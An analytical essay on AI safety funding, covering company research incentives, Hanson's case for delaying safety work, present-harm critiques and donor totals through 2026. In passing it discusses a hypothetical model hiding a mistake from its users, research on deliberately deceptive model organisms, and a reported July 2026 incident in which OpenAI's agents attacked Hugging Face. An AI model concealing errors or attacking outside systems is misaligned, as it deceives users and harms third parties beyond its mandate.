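In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018), written for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna argues that long-term safety research hardly competes with work on present harms, such as algorithmic bias. She describes their funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". Donors such as Musk and Open Philanthropy gave because they cared about advanced AI, and would probably not have paid for safety work unrelated to it, so their grants took nothing from anyone else. The institute's first grant programme also spent some of its money on current legal and economic issues. If the two kinds of work did compete, long-term research might need a frightening event to draw money and people away from present harms.

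She made a similar argument about people. Someone who cares most about social justice is more likely to study algorithmic bias, while someone more concerned with the distant future is more likely to study superintelligence. She thought the two sides competed only for media attention, and she would have been happy for the media to stop writing about superintelligence altogether. This suggests she didn't think the field needed public fear to survive.

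Krakovna's claim about people depended on the long-term field being tiny, and she said only that the "brain drain" had been negligible so far. Keeping the funding pools separate also has a drawback, because near-term donors won't replace long-term donors who leave. Recasting long-term research as relevant to present systems makes the two fields' pools overlap. Krakovna names interpretability as useful for both present and future systems, so employers in both fields will want the same interpretability researchers.

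Safety research competes for resources more directly inside a frontier lab. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among safety research, research on more capable models, and paying customers. At any given moment, giving safety research more computing power leaves less for at least one of the other two uses.

### What companies will pay for

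Baum quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, just about building bridges. AI sometimes works the same way, and companies then pay for safety as part of making the product. A cleaning robot that asked permission before throwing anything away would never make a mistake, but Amodei points out that nobody would sell one. A company therefore has to solve a small version of scalable oversight before it has a cleaning robot to sell.

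Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, using the companies' websites and a keyword search of preprints. They included only technical research that could make large-scale accidents or misuse less likely, and sorted the papers into eleven categories. For each category, they considered whether the work would help a company's reputation, help it meet regulations, or make its models more useful.

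| Category | Papers | Incentives for the company, according to Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Makes models more helpful and less offensive |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Impresses potential recruits and may lead to better models |
| Robustness (behaving well on unusual inputs) | 10 | Lets customers use models where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Help to satisfy regulators |
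| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Some remedies would make models less useful |
| Honest AI | 3 | Customers want reliable answers |
| Safety by design (alternatives to current methods that are safer from the start) | 2 | Unlikely to improve current products |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Also helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms (small models that researchers make misbehave on purpose) | 1 | May bring bad publicity, regulation and lawsuits |
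| Multi-agent safety (dangers from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Hard to tell which company is to blame |
| Control (containing untrusted models) | 0 | Little publicity value, but no strong reason to avoid it |

The four largest categories contain 69 of the 80 papers, and the companies benefit from research in all four. Commercial demand still biases the research within those categories. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to prefer human feedback methods that bring benefits soon over more speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner. Companies also have a reason to develop safety evaluations that their own models will pass.

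Delaney and colleagues identify model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design as areas where companies do little research and probably won't gain much more incentive to do it. A company that builds a deceptive model to study it may learn something important, but it also creates evidence that a court could later use to find the company negligent. Safety by design includes agent foundations, which might take many years to produce anything a company could use.

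For power-seeking, they expect companies to do more once models are capable enough to seek power in earnest. So commercial demand still depends on a visible threat in this case, because companies wait for the failure, much as a government might.

The sample has gaps. Companies don't publish everything, and robustness research is especially likely to stay private because it could help attackers. The search also missed relevant DeepMind work on multi-agent systems. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out company leaders' values, which can matter. For example, Anthropic researchers pioneered model organisms even though a company has little to gain from them.

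Even when customers will pay for safety, companies may prioritize something that sells better. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety.

### Applied work and a handful of donors

The main objection is that most of this money and interest goes to applied work. Companies pay for what helps them, researchers move towards problems they can publish on, and recasting an abstract problem as a present-day one works only when an existing system has a similar fault. Abstract research mostly has to rely on a few patrons. If two or three of them lost interest or lost their fortunes, abstract work could nearly disappear while the field as a whole kept growing.

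The best reply is that donors can fund research that others neglect. Delaney and colleagues wrote their study partly to help outside funders avoid paying for research that companies will do anyway. Donors who look for neglected problems have a reason to choose safety research, and a few of them are enough if the work is cheap. Universities and governments may also help. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that universities should take on questions that are too speculative or long-term for shareholders. The British government's research agency ARIA put £59 million into developing AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, a highly speculative goal. But it did so after ChatGPT had made people more worried about AI, so this isn't clear evidence that safety research can attract money without public alarm.

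I find the reply convincing about what patrons could do, but less so about what they will do.

Karnofsky was free to choose, and he recommended *Concrete Problems* as a guide to the research his foundation would be most excited to fund. His list of useful work included better theory, but he also wanted leading machine learning researchers to help choose the grants, and they would naturally favour work like their own.

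Abstract research also stays small for reasons other than money. Delaney and colleagues note that MIRI, long one of the main supporters of agent foundations, moved away from it because of growing pessimism about getting significant results in time. A larger budget would not obviously have changed that judgement.

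## The case for waiting until the problems are concrete

The economist Robin Hanson thinks AI will eventually deserve a great deal of attention, but that most of it should come later. He gave his reasons in a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, which published the transcript as *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He made the case again in a 2022 blog post, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*. If Hanson is right, AI safety research did not need to be a big field before any harm was visible, so its scarce funding in that period was not a failure.

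Hanson gives two general reasons to wait. People will know more later, including what advanced AI systems look like, who sells them and on what terms. Money invested now will also have grown by the time anyone spends it on research. Since these reasons apply to nearly every future problem, he thinks people who want to start early have to show that AI is an exception.

Hanson asks his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. They could have founded a field of nuclear conflict studies, but it would have had nothing useful to study for more than nine centuries. He concludes that people should build a field only shortly before they need it. But by this rule, if a field takes 15 years to build and dangerous AI is 20 years away, it is nearly time to start.

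Hanson also distinguishes solving actual problems from thinking in general terms about what could go wrong. Engineers who design a nuclear plant study failures that may never happen, but they have a specific design to work with. They can ask what would happen if one pipe burst while another was blocked, and then change the design. Hanson doubts that anyone can do much of this with only an abstract description of a system.

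Hanson would still always want some people doing abstract safety research, if only to keep checking whether it is time for everyone else to start. He thinks a hundred would probably be enough, and perhaps even ten. At $200,000 each, a hundred researchers would cost about $20 million a year, which a single patron could fund.

### Sudden or gradual progress

Waiting is a bad idea if people can't recover from the first serious failure. Yudkowsky described such a scenario, called "foom", in which one system quickly becomes able to overpower everyone else. Hanson accepts that people would have to work early if this were likely. He thinks it is unlikely because progress in most technologies is not very "lumpy", meaning that it comes from many small improvements and only occasionally from a big one.

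The chance of human-level AI arriving soon depends heavily on how lumpy progress is. Suppose we expect it to take 200 years on average. If it depends on one unpredictable breakthrough, that breakthrough has a 1 in 200 chance of coming each year, and about a 10% chance of coming within 20 years. If it depends on thousands of small advances, the timing is more predictable. Hanson suggests it might then take within 10% of 200 years, which would leave almost no chance of it arriving in the next 20.

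Hanson's evidence comes mostly from other fields. In every academic discipline, even mathematics, the most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations. The best locomotives became faster and more efficient almost steadily, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement. Hanson accepts that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was an unusually large advance, but he thinks computing had produced similar ones for 70 years. He also thinks intelligence consists of many specialised tools, so no single discovery could supply it. Experienced AI researchers had told him that progress on their own problems was slow, and he estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away.

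Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at Berkeley, agreed with almost all of this, but thought that most human tasks depend on the same few abilities, such as learning from other people. Even if these improve smoothly in AI systems, the number of tasks at which AI beats people could rise sharply once those abilities approach human level.

In the 2022 post, Hanson also argues that we already know how to limit the damage when someone loses control. A taxi firm would quickly notice and replace a scheduling AI that stopped sending cars to passengers. An AI that ran a whole firm or army could do more harm, but human managers and generals sometimes seize control too, and the usual safeguards mostly work. Hanson expects many suppliers to offer similar systems, so rival AIs would keep each other in check. If an AI-driven car or plane hurts a bystander, liability insurance can pay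 for the harm.

### Optimists who started anyway

AI Impacts interviewed Hanson for a series with people who were fairly optimistic about AI safety. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) lists the others as Shah, Paul Christiano, Adam Gleave and Ernest Davis. All of them seemed to expect AI to develop without a sudden jump. Shah, Christiano and Gleave also thought it fairly likely that developers would fix problems as they appeared. Their view is milder than Hanson's because it doesn't imply that starting early is a mistake, and all three were already working on safety. Shah, who accepted most of Hanson's argument, wrote that it implied he shouldn't be doing safety research at all.

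In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah gave a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. His main reason was that he expected AI systems to fail in small ways first. For example, once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, a lot of research on fairness followed, although companies kept using the systems. He put the chance of doom at about 70% if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week. In comments on a post by Bergal, he warned that on another day he might have said 80% or 95% instead of 90%.

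Christiano, who was on OpenAI's safety team, did a calculation that shows why an optimist might start early. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, using numbers he said he had made up, he guessed that failing to build AI that tries to do what people want would reduce the expected value of the future by 10%. He thought a thousand people working full-time for 20 years might halve that loss. Each of them would then save a thousandth of 5%, or one part in 20,000, of the future's expected value, which he called a good deal.

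Christiano did not expect the lack of concern to last. Bergal (2019) reports in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* that he thought the evidence was still too weak to justify confident pessimism, so people who weren't worried yet might become worried as AI approached human level. Gleave, a doctoral student at Berkeley, likewise expected hundreds of times more people to work on the problem when it was near. He wanted early researchers to do work that would help those people, instead of trying to solve everything themselves.

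Gleave had less faith in the AI research community than Shah did. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, he complained that it had become almost obsessed with flashy results and predicted that it would not put much effort into reliability until it faced strong commercial or outside pressure. He gave a 60–70% chance that advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm without additional safety work, though "significant risk of harm" covers much more than extinction.

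Bergal thinks the optimists' main disagreement with researchers at MIRI was partly about speed and partly about what developers do when they find a fault. MIRI's researchers expected developers to patch the fault and release the system again. Suppose a model hides a mistake from its users. The developer could train it not to hide such mistakes, or find out why it hid this one. Training it is quicker and may satisfy customers, but a more capable model might find something else to hide. Shah expected people to investigate a case like this properly, and he said historical case studies could change his mind.

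### Which work should come first

Some kinds of work lose more value than others when done early. The philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes between them in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He starts with what he calls nearsightedness, which means that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years on AI safety may later discover that another risk was more important, that regulation would have done more good, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thinks specific research done now could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

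He gives four reasons to do other work early:

- Correcting a mistake in direction saves more effort the sooner it happens. If a movement is training the wrong kind of specialist, it should find out before it has trained hundreds.
- People and organisations can use a new skill for longer if they learn it sooner.
- Early work can produce more workers later. Ord thinks an extra hour spent recruiting people could lead to a hundred extra hours of work.
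- Some research has to happen in sequence, with each result depending on the one before, so a crowd of late arrivals can't do it all at once.

Ord was least sure about the fourth. The business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, much less than several decades.

In a survey of 174 experts at the time, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Ord therefore suggested that people spend the next decade mainly on recruitment, skills and working out priorities, and do more of the research on specific risks after that. Hanson also wanted most of the specific research to come later, but he thought it was much too soon to build a field, which Ord considered one of the best things to do early. Ord's decade ended in 2024, so on his schedule, people in late 2026 should be doing more research on specific risks. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*,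 he argues that nobody can predict precisely when AI will transform the world and that people should plan their mix of work around that uncertainty.

Ord made an exception for a little early research on specific problems. It could show whether a risk was credible, and it could attract academics, donors and volunteers. He thought a movement would be extremely difficult to maintain if its work stayed too abstract for a long time.

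### When the saved money comes too late

A donor who invests $1 million at 5% a year after inflation will have about $2.65 million after 20 years. If researchers' real pay has not changed, the donor can then hire more than two and a half times as many people.

Now suppose a clear warning comes in year 20, the danger arrives in year 23, and training a researcher takes five years. A student who starts when the warning comes will be ready in year 25, two years too late. The donor can afford more students than before, but all of them will be late. The donor has to start paying in year 18, before the warning, to have someone ready when the danger arrives, and in year 15 to also get three years of research from that person by then.

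Hanson could reply that the donor should hire people who already have most of the skills. If a machine learning researcher can move into safety in one year, each recruit can do two years of work before the danger arrives, and saving looks sensible again. Hanson also suggested setting up a system to track AI progress, which might give an earlier warning. His small core of researchers could teach the newcomers.

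But salaries may rise. At $200,000 a year, $1 million buys five years of a researcher's time. $2.65 million buys only about 4.4 years if an AI boom triples salaries to $600,000.

The example also assumes that someone saves the money for AI safety. A government that spent nothing on AI safety in 2005 did not set the money aside for 2025. The country may be richer by then, but somebody still has to persuade the government to spend money on AI safety.

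Another objection to waiting is that safety can cost more to add later. An architect can add a second staircase to a drawing in an afternoon, but adding one to a finished tower means tearing out floors. Similarly, if companies build thousands of products around one method of training AI, or of giving it access to other software, changing that method later would disrupt all of them.

But an early safeguard is useful only if it is the right one. Suppose it costs $1 million now or $10 million in 20 years. At 5% interest, $3.77 million invested today would cover the later bill, so it's worth paying now only if the chance of having picked the right safeguard is better than about 27%. That is a lot of confidence to have in a safeguard for systems nobody has designed, though it is more reasonable for simple precautions, such as keeping records of what a system does. AI developers also replace their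 models often, so they have more chances to change the design than the owner of a tower does.

### When people ignore the warning

An early warning doesn't help if nobody acts on it. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, uses COVID-19 as a test. In early 2021 Soares, who ran MIRI, had urged people to get governments to take biological risks seriously, as practice for AI. He thought a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities such as spreading more easily, should have been fairly easy to get. The pandemic had killed millions of people, and in his view the research had little support beyond a handful of scientists who found it interesting. By 2022 the world was still nowhere near a ban. Soares expected a warning about AI to achieve even less, because huge commercial interests support AI and the argument against it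 is more abstract.

In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, the American government ordered limits on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A similar delay would be too long for the donor with three years' warning.

Some readers thought Soares had drawn too much from one case. One pointed out that governments had acted on the Y2K computer bug and on tracking asteroids, sometimes before any harm occurred. Another, who had worked on British policy during the pandemic, had found it easy to influence. Someone replied that AI was a much harder problem than these, so governments would have to do better than they ever had. That may be true of controlling AI worldwide, but funding research requires much less of a government than banning something. Soares's example is therefore better evidence of whether governments will restrict AI than of whether they will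 fund safety research.

People may also disagree about whether they have seen a warning. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that several warning shots had already failed because even experts couldn't agree on what was happening. A comment on the essay quotes the writer Gwern, who said that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If nothing terrible happened, one person can see a sign of disaster where another sees a minor, easily fixed bug. *Preparing for a warning shot* suggests deciding in advance how to respond, especially to ambiguous events, and complains that almost nobody is doing this.

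### How Hanson's predictions have done

Hanson predicted that many suppliers would sell AI systems of similar ability and that the systems would improve gradually. This mostly held through 2025 and 2026. Several companies sold models of similar ability, and none got so far ahead that its rivals could not catch up.

Hanson's estimate that human-level AI was at least a century away looks much worse. It cannot yet be strictly refuted, but by 2026 the same general-purpose models could write software, work on difficult mathematics and operate computers with little help. Shah had warned in 2019 that gradual progress need not be slow in calendar time, and progress since then has been both fairly gradual and very fast. Hanson's case against building a field depended on having plenty of time, and he told AI Impacts that he had no objection to Christiano's research strategy if human-level AI was likely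 within 20 years.

Hanson also argued that AI had a long way to go because no machine could do everything a cockroach does. But an AI system evidently does not need a cockroach's full range of abilities to do real damage, since OpenAI's models were capable enough to attack Hugging Face in July 2026.

So far, the attack supports his prediction that concrete signs of trouble would appear before it was too late. By his own argument, people should now work on the problems that have appeared, though he could still recommend waiting on the more abstract ones.

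But he had also written that he wasn't especially threatened by someone else losing control of their own firm, and in this case the victim was a company that had not built the models. Insurance might pay for damage like that, but it would be much less useful if the next failure were too large for any insurer to cover.

Nobody yet knows whether developers will fix the causes of such failures or only patch the symptoms. Shah was still hopeful in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, saying he knew of no particularly compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default.

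Hanson also worried that decades of early warnings would make people stop listening, as he thinks enthusiasts for space colonisation have done by promoting their cause too early. So far this has not happened. The 2023 statement on extinction risk and the Bletchley Park summit both came after many years of warnings from people like Yudkowsky.

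## The case that speculative risk already draws too much

Some researchers who study present harms, such as biased software, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers, think fear that AI will cause human extinction takes resources from people AI is already hurting. Other critics, including the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt and David Sacks, who became President Trump's AI and crypto czar, think rich donors paid for that fear in the first place.

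### What present-harm researchers say they are losing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of the most powerful models for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but some researchers on present harms objected that it put speculative dangers ahead of damage the industry was already doing. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) use this dispute to introduce two camps, which they call Ethics and Alignment. They stress that both are caricatures and that many people fit neither.

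People on the Ethics side complain that Alignment has been better organised, better at recruiting college students, and better at getting sympathetic people into influential jobs, and that governments have framed some of their responses to AI in Alignment's terms. As a result, they say, regulators, academics and funders have less time and money for harms that are already happening. People on the Alignment side dispute that this imbalance exists.

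The definition of "AI safety" can shift money toward speculative risk without anyone intending it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the boundaries of a field affect which projects get priority and which experts policymakers listen to. Suppose a government sets aside £100 million for "AI safety". If officials take the term to mean preventing catastrophes, a team that studies biased hiring software can't apply, even though nobody has cancelled a grant for research on bias. Present-harm research could plausibly lose funding this way, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't measure how often it happens.

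Bristow and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from how likely each side thinks an uncontrollable AI system is. Alignment researchers generally expect such systems to be possible eventually, while ethics researchers consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future, which would make almost any spending on the problem too much. Their values also differ, since alignment researchers mostly want to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, and ethics researchers give priority to people who are already badly off. Better records of who received grants would not settle either disagreement.

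### Money, students and ministers' time

The largest donors' record supports Krakovna's view that the two kinds of AI research mostly draw on separate pools of money. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have given away more than $4 billion, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, and the largest share went to global health, including work on malaria and vitamin A deficiency. If they had never worried about AI, they would probably have given more to global health. Their foundation, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), funds some causes in the United States, but The Next Web reports that its chief executive, Alexander Berger, sees less need there because other funders already cover those causes fairly well.

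Students' and policymakers' time is harder to share. A student usually writes one thesis, and a minister who spends the afternoon on extinction can't spend it on facial recognition. The complaint is more convincing here, although policymakers do not always act on warnings about extinction. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses at length, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords later took a similar position, calling fears for human existence exaggerated and saying they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as disinformation and child abuse material. The Lords added, however, that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

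The two kinds of research also overlap. Bristow and colleagues point out that both camps want stronger regulation, support many of the same proposals, and doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously. A law requiring companies to let outsiders inspect their models could help researchers looking for racial bias as well as those looking for deception.

### Do frightening headlines distract people?

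*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that tested part of the complaint. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Nobody took part twice. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

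One group in each experiment read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter if they happened.

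The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. In the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and in the third by 0.25. The distraction complaint predicts that they would also lower concern about immediate harms. The effects on those ratings were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
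|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
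| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and anyone who tests that many will find some apparent effects by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upward.

Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The second experiment found a fall of 0.42 points, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The title's "do not distract" is therefore a little too strong, but the experiments do not consistently support the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. Participants in the third experiment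 thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whether or not they had seen alarming headlines.

But participants could worry about bias and extinction at once, whereas a foundation that has spent its annual budget on one can't spend it on the other. The experiments also used headlines that had already been chosen. In an actual newspaper, a front-page story about extinction may replace one about a wrongful arrest, and readers never see the story that was dropped. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence against a claim about public concern than against the complaint about money, students and policy.

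### Who gains from the alarm

Critics disagree about who benefits from fear of AI. Sacks blames donors who want to restrict the industry. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thinks talk of an apocalypse helps the industry's executives, who get rich while the public overlooks data centres and AI weapons. AlgorithmWatch, in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares the AI industry to the tobacco industry, but thinks it more likely that company heads saw how well the story worked than that they secretly agreed to tell it.

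Bristow and colleagues list several ways a company could benefit from warning about its own product. In doing so, it also tells investors and recruits that the product is extraordinarily powerful. It can support rules for some future superintelligence while avoiding rules about copyright or surveillance today. If the rules are burdensome, a large company can afford to follow them, but a small competitor may not be able to.

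Zvi replies in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that companies running a marketing campaign about extinction would not discourage their own employees from talking about it, and the most worried employees would not have to resign before speaking freely. This is a good argument against the idea that the alarm is entirely marketing. It is weaker against the idea that companies use the alarm, since an executive might welcome a controlled warning in a speech and still dislike an uncontrolled one from a junior researcher.

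The donors' own investments don't fully support either account. Forbes India reports that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017 and that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. They probably would not have funded two leading AI companies if they were trying to destroy the industry. The Anthropic stake was worth an estimated $500 million by November 2025. The couple had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year, partly to remove any appearance of a conflict of interest. Tuna compares AI to nuclear power. She thinks better regulation could have prevented the early nuclear accidents and left that industry more room to grow.

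### Did donors buy public fear?

In November 2025, Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for American distrust of AI, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

The gap between China and the United States can't show this on its own, because the two countries differ in many ways, including their media, politics and recent economic growth. A better test would compare the United States with other rich democracies where these donors spend less. In the survey that Sacks's figures appear to come from, Canadians and the Dutch were about as sceptical as Americans.

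Americans also distrust AI mostly for reasons other than the ones donors paid to promote. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people worry about cheating, bias and job loss. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest the same. According to the newsletter directory Reletter, Weiss-Blatt herself wrote in 2026 that years of messages about extinction had failed to resonate with the public. She can still argue that the money influenced politicians, but this evidence makes it harder to blame donors for the public's distrust.

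Some donors and campaigners pay to spread alarm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, began paying popular video makers to cover the subject. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science show *SciShow* got 1.8 million. The newspaper calls this a change of strategy from the previous decade, when donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade elite institutions. That spending created a supply of people who went on to work in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

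The biggest rise in public attention came after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026 with a post about the danger. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the online panic that followed. Tenbarge was unimpressed in *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (2026), noting reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or a few months at most. Zvi quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. Donors had been spending for more than a decade, so their money does not explain why the jump came that week. They may have helped prepare for it by funding groups that could brief politicians once politicians wanted to listen.

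AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues for voters. In Shor's polling, 80% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job loss within five to ten years, and 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

### Adding up the money

Weiss-Blatt's estimates of the money behind the alarm about AI have grown quickly. In the Techdirt article *2023*, about that year's "AI panic", she wrote that effective altruists had put half a billion dollars into the field since 2014. In a later post, saved on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, she pointed out that this total and a newer one of $883 million both left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Including it raised the totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The total on her October 2026 map is about $2.9 billion, which combines past grants, transfers and projections.

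These figures count different kinds of money. Suppose a donor gives $100 million to a foundation, which passes $60 million to a grant-making charity, which passes $50 million to researchers. Adding every payment gives $210 million, although the donor gave only $100 million and researchers have received only half of that. Including another $90 million that the donor is expected to give over the next few years brings the total to $300 million. Even if each number is accurate, the total doesn't measure what the field has spent.

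The Future of Life Institute's $665 million raises a similar problem. Most of it came from a single gift of cryptocurrency in 2021, which the institute could spend over many years. Including the $665 million more than doubled Weiss-Blatt's first total, but the increase did not reflect any new hiring of researchers.

Other tallies are very different. A *New York Post* article covers a Bull Moose Project report that says a network centred on Coefficient Giving has already spent $5.9 billion and that donors have pledged another $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the article deceptive. The *Post* article puts donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations at just over $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. Treating the full $5.9 billion as spending on an AI campaign could be badly misleading, especially since Coefficient's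 main donors have given more to global health than to any other cause.

Weiss-Blatt's map is better evidence that the field depends on a few donors. She calls the field "top down" rather than grassroots, and names Open Philanthropy as its largest funder by far. Adelstein objects that an earlier version of the map includes hundreds of separate university labs, nonprofits and blogs, which don't necessarily coordinate. Both can be right, since organisations can choose their own work and still share the same few donors.

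A map of payments can't show whether a danger is real, or whether a given payment was for spreading alarm about it. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient helped start and still funds Redwood Research, one of the groups OpenAI turned to after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The total on such a map would not distinguish a grant to Redwood from a payment to a video maker. A critic could object that people who already feared AI were paying the investigators. That is a fair reason to check Redwood's findings, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

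### Compared with what?

Safety donors usually reply by pointing to what companies spend on AI itself. Tuna says hundreds of billions of dollars are going into making AI more capable. If that were only $200 billion in a single year, Weiss-Blatt's $2.9 billion would be less than 1.5% of it, even though the $2.9 billion covers many years and includes money not yet spent.

The comparison makes it hard to believe that safety research is draining money from the AI industry. But it doesn't show that safety research needs more money, because much of the industry's spending goes on chips and data centres, which theorists need very little of. It also doesn't measure political influence, since a few million dollars can pay for many meetings with legislators.

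Political spending is a better basis for comparing influence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reports that the technology industry launched a $100 million political fund to support AI, so safety donors have well-funded opponents. But researchers who study biased hiring software could accept these figures and still feel crowded out, because they have neither the industry's money nor a donor like Dustin Moskovitz.

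## What the funding record shows, from the first donors to the 2026 incidents

Donors funded AI safety research long before any AI system did serious damage. It is harder to tell whether visible danger then brought in more money, because spending was already growing fast when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

The field has no official accounts, so the totals come from people who add up grants and budgets. For the early years, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) counts spending by organisations that explicitly work on existential risk from superintelligence, including strategy and outreach but not ordinary computer science that might later prove useful. For 2024, an estimate from public grant databases counts grants for reducing the risks of advanced AI. The two main sources for 2025 and 2026 are the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by the charitable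 funding platform Manifund, and *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a post by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder.

| Year | Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by organisations working explicitly on existential risk from AI | *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Same | Same |
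| 2016 | $6.56 million | Same | Same |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | Same, as a forecast from February 2017 | Same |
| February to August 2022 | About $32 million | AI safety grants by the FTX Future Fund only | Grant databases |
| 2023 | About $46 million | AI safety grants by Open Philanthropy only | Grant databases |
| 2024 | $111.2 million | Grants by the main donors and public funds, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy and $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant databases |
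| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351 million | Same | Same |
| 2025 | About $566 million | Sum of estimated giving by eight funders, with some double counting | Manifund |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | Coefficient's commitments, if it stayed on track after September | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | About $1.85 billion | Sum of expected giving by 13 funders, with some double counting | Manifund |

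These rows do not form one series. For 2024, the grant databases list $63.6 million from the same foundation, while the foundation itself reports $168 million, which also covers security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). Its technical safety team alone gave $46 million that year, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). On the foundation's own definition, its spending roughly doubled to $351 million in 2025, but comparing that figure with the $63.6 million would wrongly suggest that it grew more than fivefold. Some later writers put the whole field at about $9 million in 2017, a little below the forecast in the table.

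The sums from Manifund's estimates include some money twice, such as Coefficient's grants to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants. Coefficient's 2026 commitments include money that grantees will spend later, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

The rows after 2017 also leave out the safety teams that AI companies pay for themselves. An estimate from around 2023 put the cost of these teams at $32 million a year across four companies, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The figure is the number of safety staff multiplied by their average pay, then doubled to cover offices, computing and other expenses.

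### Before ChatGPT

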